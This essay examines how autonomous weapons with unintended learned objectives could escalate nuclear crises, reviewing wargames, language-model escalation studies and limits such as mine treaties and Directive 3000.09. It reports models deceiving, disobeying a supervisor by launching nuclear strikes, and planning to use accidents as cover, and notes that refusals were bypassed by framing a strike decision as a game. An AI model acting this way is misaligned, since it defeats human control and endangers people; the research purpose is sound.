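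The point about misjudgement fits the hypothetical strait far better than the point about time, which concerns fast missiles much more than drones. A boat travelling at 40 knots would not reduce the time leaders have to make a nuclear decision. But neither navy could test its drones against the other's beforehand, so either could misjudge how they would interact. If one side's drones also had an objective that their own engineers didn't know about, even full disclosure would not have revealed it.

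### Whether Horowitz's argument covers stray weapons

Horowitz mainly explains what states will choose to do with AI in and around their nuclear forces. The owner of the hypothetical drones made no such choice. It bought them to escort merchant ships, which it could have done even if it were completely confident in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the 2019 paper, Horowitz and his colleagues predict that states will accept more autonomy in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones. Confidence in its nuclear forces therefore gives the owner little protection against this kind of accident, although the general caution of armed forces might provide some.

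His argument applies better to the rival whose forces the drones disturb than to the drones' owner. A rival with many submarines at sea and missiles on land could lose a radar ship and wait for an explanation, but waiting would be much harder for one with only four submarines, three of them trapped. The rival's confidence therefore matters most in the strait, and the drones' owner can do little to provide it.

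Fear of escalation also won't restrain the owner, because it works on leaders who know they are near a dangerous line, and the owner doesn't know that its drones have reached one. The same fear could still keep the rival from hitting back.

Horowitz partly recognises the problem. He writes that command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces could put nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional war, and that conventional uses of AI could strain stability even if every state used AI safely in its nuclear forces. He doesn't develop either point very far in his paper. He seems to answer the fear of automated launch well and the fear of drones hunting submarines reasonably well, but he only partly addresses the risk of a stray weapon hitting the wrong radar.

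### The most exposed rivalries

If entanglement is a danger, the United States and China are probably the pair most exposed to it. Johnson notes that China mixes nuclear and conventional missiles, that the United States prefers to attack command systems, and that both are ready to use cyberweapons early. Acton adds that if China adopted a policy of launching under attack, American strikes on its warning systems could make Beijing fear losing its nuclear forces unless it used them. The 2026 evidence from Richter and Tom suggests that China is moving toward such a policy.

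The risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation between Russia and NATO is almost as great. Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023) calls it serious and underrated, partly because Russia's command systems were deteriorating and under attack. Acton notes that NATO has few troops in the Baltic states, so in a war it would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements to arrive.

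Horowitz's list is somewhat different because he starts from how vulnerable a state feels. He names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might find automation tempting, and thinks Russia may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. He also treats Russia as the main exception to his claim that states won't put nuclear weapons on crewless vehicles, since it has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* also lists potentially vulnerable nuclear forces in China, Russia and Pakistan as a source of danger. Posen doubted that small and medium nuclear powers could easily reach a stable balance. Acton expected entanglement between any two nuclear-armed states but had not studied how severe it is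 between India and Pakistan.

Blocked submarine routes would matter most to China and Britain. According to the 2019 paper, only their missile submarines have to pass through narrow waters to reach positions from which they can hit their main targets. China can fall back on its land-based missiles, and has since begun to field a longer-range submarine missile that reduces the need to leave home waters. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. It always has one on patrol, so closing the waters off its base wouldn't disarm the country at once, but Britain would have no other nuclear force if the patrol ended before the route reopened.

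## What simulated crises have shown

Real crises provide little evidence about how nuclear-armed rivals behave when both have AI weapons. The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan was probably the first in which two such rivals both used AI-augmented weapons, according to Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). Researchers have therefore turned to wargames. In some, people play governments whose forces include autonomous systems, and in others, language models play the governments.

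### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give their machines and used the settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than crewless ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

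If governments turn up a weapon's autonomy to show determination, as the players did, a rival in the invented strait could take drones firing without any sign of human approval for the same kind of signal.

Laird, who co-wrote the report, explains the worry about calming signals in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). One side might reduce its operations to show restraint or make room for talks, but a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could attack during the lull. A pause could therefore bring more fire, whereas in the simple model of two swarms it could end the spiral, because the other side's drones only responded to what the first side did.

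RAND calls the report exploratory. One wargame can show that a path to escalation is plausible, but not how often players would take it or whether they would also have escalated with slower weapons.

Wargames also have trouble representing a weapon that surprises its makers, because a simulated weapon that follows a game designer's rules can't acquire an objective the designer didn't think of. For example, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, modified the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include fully autonomous vehicles.

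### CSIS's games on unknown algorithms

*Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test that the think tank CSIS ran in early 2023. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of "Green State", whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, "Purple State". The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its forces and decision-making, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. The briefings were otherwise identical, and the organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance so that it escalated in every round.

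In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The groups did not differ significantly in the kind or forcefulness of the responses they chose, but the informed group chose more of the weakest signals (10 against 4) and the other group made more mid-range choices (23 against 14). CSIS interprets the mid-range choices as attempts to probe an opponent the players didn't understand.

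Purple then attacked two bases with missiles, and in the last round it launched widespread strikes on early-warning radars, satellites and airfields. Players' responses differed significantly only in that round, when those who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes in return and those who didn't chose a stronger conventional attack. Some of the latter defended their choice as "escalating to de-escalate". The two groups' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly.

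This result is fragile. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups, and one was statistically significant. If knowledge of Purple's AI made no difference and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The five null results are not strong evidence either, because a moderate effect could have gone undetected with so few players. CSIS itself asks for more players, more of them from outside the United States, and more levels of AI capability.

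If the difference is real, it suggests that ignorance of a rival's algorithms does the most harm after shooting has begun. In the hypothetical strait, the rival would know no more than the second group did, and the drones' owner could not have told it more. But Purple's moves in the game were all deliberate, so the players never had to decide whether a machine had gone wrong.

### A malfunction in the script

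A game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution did include a malfunction. In autumn 2025, Keating, a journalist, joined a team playing China's military leadership in a crisis over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The team agreed, on condition that a person gave the final order to fire.

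A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of those aboard. American politicians called for retaliation, US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and the team's intelligence sources reported that Washington was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan. Keating writes that all the groups kept the requirement for human approval, however dangerous the crisis became.

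This game comes closest to the invented strait, but the organisers scripted the malfunction, so it is evidence of how people handle such an incident, not of how likely one is. It also supports the sceptics on one point, since experienced players chose not to hand over control when they could have, although in the story the system fired despite their caution.

The scripted malfunction was a single attack, which a government can apologise for and promise won't happen again. Drones with an emergent goal would attack again the next time a boat entered the strait, despite that promise. A game would need several rounds of such attacks to show how the rival reacted.

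### Language models as governments

Language models can play far more wargames than officials have time for. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), put five models in charge of invented nations. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are all now long out of date. They could choose actions ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that all five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

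Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. According to Fujimoto and Benz, models in these simulations took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk of such behavior.

This kind of disobedience is closer to the claim about weapons than ordinary escalation is, because the model wasn't simply following its latest order. But it doesn't necessarily show an emergent goal. A model told to protect a country might launch a forbidden strike because it still gives priority to that first instruction, and the strike would then be a drastic way of carrying it out. One test would be to remove both the threat and the original task and see whether the model still tried to launch, just as the invented drones could be sent to sea without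 a convoy.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had thirty options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had limits of 12 to 20 turns.

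By Payne's count, 95% of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. When one model took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest action was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, in about 7% of choices.

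The 95% may be somewhat too high. Payne counts every action from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards as tactical use, but two of the higher options are threats to attack cities or preparations for an attack. In one game, Claude chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack gained less territory until one side had crossed the threshold for nuclear use. The models did not see the numerical values assigned to the options, but they saw the results of every turn and could learn from them. In one scenario, the models were also told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

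A related objection is that the Cold War setting pushed the models into familiar roles. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence that they would use nuclear weapons as readily in a game with neutral rules.

Payne's games also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of coming out one to three steps more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the model whose action changed was told it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lesser action that an accident escalated. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once.

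Some models tried to use their own accidents to their advantage. Claude wrote in its reasoning that one accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness it had gained from another. A human government could be tempted to do the same. The owner of the hypothetical drones might find a closed strait useful and let its rival think it had closed the strait on purpose, which would make any later denial even harder to believe.

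These accidents are still a poor imitation of an emergent goal, because they strike at random.

Restraint was the nearest thing in the study to an objective that the game did not assign. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept avoiding escalation even as it lost territory, and it lost all four games against the other two models. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had made de-escalation a goal in itself for the model, although he notes that outsiders can't prove this. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, often by making nuclear threats or using nuclear weapons. A tester who saw only the games without a deadline would have thought the model almost too peaceful.

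### Prompts, options and deadlines

Other experiments have varied the conditions one at a time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers but nuclear threats in 8–22%.

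GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from counting by game instead of by answer. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its turns would use them at least once in about 20% of eleven-turn games. If it made a nuclear threat or used nuclear weapons in 15% of its turns, it would do so at least once in about 83% of those games.

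Game length can't explain the effect of deadlines, however. GPT-5.2 reached Payne's threshold for nuclear use in all eight games with a deadline but only one of the six without, even though games without a deadline lasted almost twice as long on average. Payne's deadlines came with their own scenarios, some of them desperate, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of a deadline separately. In its basic game, 65% of runs ended in war, but when the researchers told the four models that the game would last exactly ten periods, every run did. Letting the models communicate made war less common. The study's totals for 320 games imply that about 43% of the games with communication ended in war.

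When players face a deadline or know when a game will end, they lose the reason to protect a relationship that would otherwise continue. Real crises rarely have a fixed last turn, so games that impose one probably exaggerate the danger of escalation. But leaders who think they must act before their submarines become trapped may feel they are in such a game.

Alarming language made less difference than a deadline. When Jensen and colleagues added that the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or use significantly more often. The largest increase was about 8 percentage points. The country the model was advising mattered more, with an average rate of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which used a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight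 of its models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion, though Claude Opus 4.7 did so only slightly.

The available options could also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all the subjects tested, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined existing options or attached conditions to them. Of the proposals that the two human coders did not match to the model's usual answer, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. Missing options therefore explain at most some of the escalation, and in Payne's games the models had peaceful options but did not choose them.

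### Training texts and the absence of stakes

Panda, who studies nuclear escalation, and Reddie, a wargaming expert, find the models' aggression unsurprising. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the available writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. War novels and films could also push models toward aggression.

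None of the studies here tested this by training the same model on different texts, and developers don't disclose what their models were trained on. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It gave nine models the same nuclear scenario and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons differs from English writing, but the language could also affect the models' reasoning in other ways.

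In the same study, several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Game results may overstate how likely a model is to recommend a strike when asked directly. The difference also shows how easily a planner could get around a refusal by presenting a real decision as a game.

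Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. Neither the models nor the experts faced real consequences, so the lack of real stakes can't fully explain the difference.

### Language models and drone controllers

Games in which language models play presidents provide little data about how a policy that steers a boat would behave. A language model can discuss reputation and honour, while the hypothetical drones have no information that a nuclear rival exists. Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models and not about human behaviour in conflict.

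The simulations are more relevant to the people deciding how to respond. Keating reports that, according to US officials, the American military widely used Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, and that the general commanding US forces in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT. Even if governments keep nuclear launch decisions for themselves, a model's advice could still influence them.

An officer in the rival navy might ask such a model how to respond to the closed strait. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

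### Testing the claim itself

None of the games described here used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to control the weapons, which an experiment on emergent goals would have to do. Researchers could train 300 groups of simulated escort drones with slightly different rewards and traffic. Half the groups would always train with a convoy, and the other half would sometimes train without one. The researchers would then test all the groups without a convoy and count how many kept clearing the water. If none of the 150 groups that had always trained with a convoy did so, the rule of three would put the true rate for that kind of training below about 2%, with 95% confidence.

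The next stage would need people to play the two navies. Some teams would play the rival navy and watch drones from one of the faulty groups close the strait. Others would watch drones with ordinary faults, such as jammed rudders or broken sensors, in an otherwise identical crisis. A third set would watch a deliberate blockade. Each team would estimate the chance that the owner had ordered what it saw, then choose a response. Teams playing the owner would see only what an officer ashore would see, so the researchers could measure how long they took to suspect a fault and recall the drones.

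The learned policy should control the drones live, because the rival's reactions might create situations that were not in its training. A recording would not show any escalation that resulted.

This would be a large experiment. If 30% of teams would use force after ordinary faults and 60% after an emergent goal, researchers would need about 40 teams per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four people per team, comparing just those two conditions would take 320 players, about eleven times as many as CSIS had. Language models could replace human players cheaply, but the models' tendency to escalate would then be hard to separate from the effect of the drones.

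The results of the two stages could also differ. If almost none of the trained groups closed the strait, the claim would be doubtful even if every human team mistook the closure for a blockade. If many groups closed it but their owners usually recalled them within hours, the fault would be common but the danger of war much smaller.

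## Limits on the weapons and agreements between states

Governments can limit what a badly trained weapon can do before they know how common training faults are. Most of the limits they have adopted or discussed aim to stop weapons from hitting the wrong target. A weapon with the wrong objective may still recognise every target correctly, so only some of these limits would restrain it.

### Limits outside the learned policy

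Engineers can restrict a weapon's area, operating time, ammunition and targets with hand-written code or physical parts. These restrictions limit how far a weapon with the wrong objective can go in closing an area, but they do not prevent training from producing that objective.

Suppose the invented strait is 20 km wide and 40 km long, and the sea drones can't fire outside it. The drones could close the whole strait without breaking this rule. A much tighter limit would move with the convoy, allowing the drones to fire only on vessels within 3 km of a merchant ship. Around a single ship, that is an area of about 28 square kilometres, or 3.5% of the strait. This limit works whatever objective the drones have learned, provided they have accurate positions for themselves and the ship. An enemy could shift the permitted area by sending false satellite-navigation signals.

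A time limit is simple for a one-way weapon, which can disarm itself if it finds no target within, say, an hour. It is less effective for drones that return to port, because an owner who still regards them as escorts will reset the limit each time they return.

Even if the owner keeps reloading the weapons, an ammunition limit at least makes someone handle them more often. If each of the twenty drones carried one missile instead of six, the group would run out in half a day at 40 shots a day. The owner could require an officer to review each drone's record before anyone reloaded it. That review would probably reveal shots at fishing boats far from any convoy on the first day, so the limit would also help operators notice the fault. The drawback is that the group couldn't stop thirty attack boats with only twenty missiles.

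Limits on target types are the most useful limits for preventing attacks on the wrong targets, but the least useful for containing a wrong objective. If the drones could fire only at warships, and recognised them reliably, the fishing crews would be safe. But the drones could still attack the rival's patrol boats and its radar ship, and sinking those would escalate the crisis much faster than sinking a trawler. Engineers could add a list of ships that the drones must never attack, but they wouldn't know to include a ship whose nuclear role was unknown to their government.

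### What the rules on mines require

States have written limits of this kind on mines for more than a century. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that broke loose and kept killing Chinese fishermen and sailors after the fighting ended. The Hague convention of 1907 on submarine mines therefore forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break free. States that lay anchored mines must do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If those states stop watching the mines, they must warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

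An equivalent rule for the hypothetical drones would disarm them an hour after they lost contact with the officer ashore, so jamming that prevented a recall would not leave them armed indefinitely. But the rule would not apply while the radio still worked, and the drones could do most of their damage during that time, while the officer thought they were fighting off attackers.

The convention's wording also covers only mines that explode on contact, not the magnetic mines that navies introduced later. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by today's training methods could similarly fail to cover weapons trained with newer ones.

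Amended Protocol II, which states adopted in 1996 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), sets maximum failure rates for the mechanisms that disable some mines. It governs mines on land and does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

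If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails no more than 10% of the time, the backup can fail up to 1% of the time, because 10% of 1% is one in 1,000. Testing the mechanisms separately takes far fewer trials. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show directly that the combined failure rate is no more than one in 1,000, but only about 30 for the first mechanism and 300 for the second. They could also run these trials indoors, because a battery runs down at much the same rate whether or not a convoy is nearby.

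This precedent is useful against a wrong objective because the mechanism is physical, and a flat battery stops a weapon whatever it has learned. But the permitted times are far too long for a crisis, and a drone that recharges in port would never reach them. Engineers would need a separate timer, measured in hours, that the learned policy could not reset.

China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, which all have nuclear weapons, have joined the protocol. They have therefore already accepted numerical limits on how often a weapon that acts without an operator may fail, though that weapon is much simpler than an armed drone.

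### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the full text of Directive 3000.09, doesn't apply to mines but contains similar ideas. It calls for enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing.

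Limits on the duration and area of each engagement would stop a missile that chased one target for too long or too far. They would do less about the hypothetical drones, because each attack on a fishing boat might last only a few minutes and stay inside the strait. Together, the attacks would close the strait without any one of them exceeding the limits.

Two other provisions address the problem more directly. One calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. If reviewers enforced it strictly, it could keep opaque learned policies out of weapons and so prevent the first step towards escalation. But the directive calls for an "appropriate" degree of auditability and explainability, which leaves reviewers a lot of discretion. The other provision requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That wording covers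 emergent goals as well as ordinary malfunctions, but somebody must first recognise the behaviour as unintended.

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A substantial change in its algorithms, mission or operating environment requires a new review. The directive exempts some weapons that an operator supervises, including those that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. An American version of the invented escort might well qualify for this exemption. Exempt weapons must still pass tests, but the exemption depends on how the military intends to use them, and emergent goals are by definition unintended.

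It is hard to judge how strictly the Pentagon applies any of this. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about specific weapons that have gone through the process.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September, so some provisions of the 2023 text may no longer apply. The memorandum also requires annual reviews, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy has never had a fixed revision cycle before. These reviews could quickly add lessons from accidents, or they could loosen the rules a little each time.

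A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to warn about a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards would raise the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents so that allies would close their bases or airspace to American forces. An emergent goal would suit that tactic unusually well because an adversary could trigger the same behaviour repeatedly. Once it had worked out what set the drones off, it could lure a third country's trawlers towards them.

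A US defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the existing review process into law, require ways for operators to intervene or end an attack, and make weapons record how they selected targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A unit might see one shot at an empty-handed fishing crew as a recognition error, but ten similar reports from drones running the same network would suggest a shared fault.

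Liang called the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's budget request would have cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. That office would have been responsible for checking that these weapons work as expected against a real adversary.

### Deveraux's rules for commanders

The directive says much more about developing autonomous weapons than about using them. Deveraux proposes to fill the gap with four "pillars", written for the officers who would send such weapons into action:

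- Certification means training the people who plan for and use the weapons, with a formal qualification and one organisation in charge of standards.
- Authority sets out what a commander must do before a launch. Deveraux argues that planning by a certified staff is enough to count as appropriate human judgement, and warns against keeping the decision at too high a level.
- Restrictions limit targets and situations, mostly through a checklist for each mission, since blanket rules could make the weapons useless.
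- Accountability requires an investigation when a mission goes wrong and a database of mishaps, like the one the American military keeps for aviation safety.

All four depend on the claim that people always control autonomous weapons, because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux uses this claim to answer critics who look only at the last seconds before a strike. It is a good answer for a weapon that follows written rules, but less convincing for a learned policy, because the designers chose the reward and the simulator but not the objective that resulted from training.

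The commander in the invented strait could fully satisfy the first two pillars by having certified staff plan a lawful escort and authorise it properly, but the drones would still close the strait. The checklist might help if it included a question about what the drones should do after the convoy had gone, but only if engineers turned the answer into a limit that the policy couldn't override.

Accountability works only after the first mistake, but it suits the problem of a wrong objective quite well, because the same fault will produce the same kind of incident again. The advice on authority has a drawback that Deveraux's land-based examples don't show. A junior commander may launch faster, but is less likely to know where the rival keeps its missile submarines.

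### Zones, hotlines and incidents at sea

Measures between states mostly act on a later step in escalation, when the adversary decides what the weapons' behaviour means. The simplest is to announce an exclusion zone, as Britain did in 1982 around the Falkland Islands, with a radius of 200 nautical miles. Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, an influential but non-binding statement of the law of naval warfare, states must publicly declare such a zone's location, extent and duration, and the ordinary laws of war still apply inside it.

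Announcing where weapons will engage keeps innocent vessels away from weapons that might mistake them for targets. But if the weapons pursue the wrong objective, the announcement could make their owner look dishonest. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical drones announces that they will engage only within 3 km of the convoy, and they start firing at 10 km. The rival would add the broken promise to its evidence of a blockade. The owner would also have a clear sign that something was wrong, which it would have lacked without the announcement.

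But the rival might not assume that a shot outside the zone was a malfunction. Britain had warned that it might attack threatening ships outside the zone it had declared, and it deliberately sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* there, killing 323 people.

Hotlines let governments explain their actions to each other. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. An owner that can't explain what its drones did can say little that the rival would believe, but the hotline could be just as useful for receiving information. If jamming or a poor display hid the shootings from the officer ashore, the rival could send times, positions and video. The owner might then discover the fault hours or days sooner.

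Calls between governments during a crisis work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement went further by regulating behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes colliding. The two governments agreed that their ships would stay well clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. They also agreed to give advance notice of dangerous activities and meet every year to review incidents.

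Engineers could program some of these rules into crewless boats as hand-written limits, which would hold even if the policy had learned the wrong objective. They would have to choose a distance themselves, because the agreement doesn't specify how many metres "well clear" is. The annual meetings would also help with recurring faults, because the two navies could compare a series of encounters, but a year is too long to wait in a crisis. The agreement may not cover sea drones, because it defines a warship partly by its having a crew under naval discipline.

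Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre have proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near each other, to reduce accidental escalation and doubt about whether anyone intended a machine's actions. No rival states have adopted such an agreement.

Such an agreement might be most useful if it included an action that an aggressor would be reluctant to take. Suppose both states had promised to withdraw any autonomous weapon within a day of a complaint, and that 90% of innocent owners and 10% of aggressors would keep the promise. If the rival's analysts put the chance of a deliberate blockade at 69%, a withdrawal would lower their estimate to 20%, and a failure to withdraw would raise it to 95%. An innocent owner whose drones couldn't receive the recall would therefore look guiltier than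 if it had never made the promise. The agreement would need to require drones to disarm themselves when they lost contact, so that jamming couldn't make an accident look like aggression.

### Declarations on military AI and nuclear decisions

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, asks states to give military AI well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, train its users to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

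If states followed the declaration, it would address several of the steps that lead to escalation, and its clause on unintended behaviour would cover weapons that pursue the wrong objective. But it mostly repeats rules the Pentagon had already set for itself, and each government judges its own compliance. It also does nothing to reassure a rival that hasn't endorsed it.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This one-sentence statement is the main commitment on nuclear weapons, but the two presidents did not define control or set up inspections.

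The sentence covers only the last step, the decision to launch nuclear weapons. If both governments kept their word, no machine could by itself turn a clash in the strait into a nuclear launch. But leaders could still order a launch after a drone had sunk a radar ship or trapped their submarines, and the statement doesn't cover conventional weapons near nuclear forces. A promise to keep autonomous weapons away from submarine bases and early-warning radars would address that danger more directly, but it would be harder to agree on, because each side would have to reveal something about what it wanted to protect.

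The Senate committee's bill would have made part of this commitment American law by forbidding the use of AI and autonomous systems to decide on a nuclear launch. Liang notes that the bill did not adopt another senator's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Instead, the convention's 128 member states gave a group of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

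The CCW decides by consensus, so a few states could block what most wanted. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

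Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but JURIST describes the same outcome. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one.

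Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

In a 2018 working paper for these talks, China described the weapons it had in mind as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last characteristic comes closer to an emergent goal than anything in the American directive, but a weapon would apparently need all five to count. The invented drones would fall outside the definition because they obey a recall when they receive it and stopped learning when engineers froze their policy.

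Until at least 2028, the Geneva decision changes none of the steps by which an unintended objective could escalate a crisis. The experts could still add limits on the area and duration of a weapon's operation, which would constrain a weapon with a wrong objective. They could also settle for restating existing duties towards civilians, which would constrain it much less.

### Inspecting software

Even if states agreed on limits, they would struggle to check one another's compliance. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with nuclear arms control, in which inspectors could measure physical things. A 1987 US–Soviet treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

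Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for reading a neural network's internal workings are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. They also draw on work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who pointed out that private companies lead AI development, that advances don't require large, visible factories, and that the technology can change while diplomats are still negotiating.

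A wrong objective adds a difficulty that nuclear inspectors did not have, because the weapon's owner may not know about it, whereas a government that hides missiles knows that it has them. The owner of the invented drones could hand over every file and honestly declare that the drones only protect convoys, and both sides could then sign a false report.

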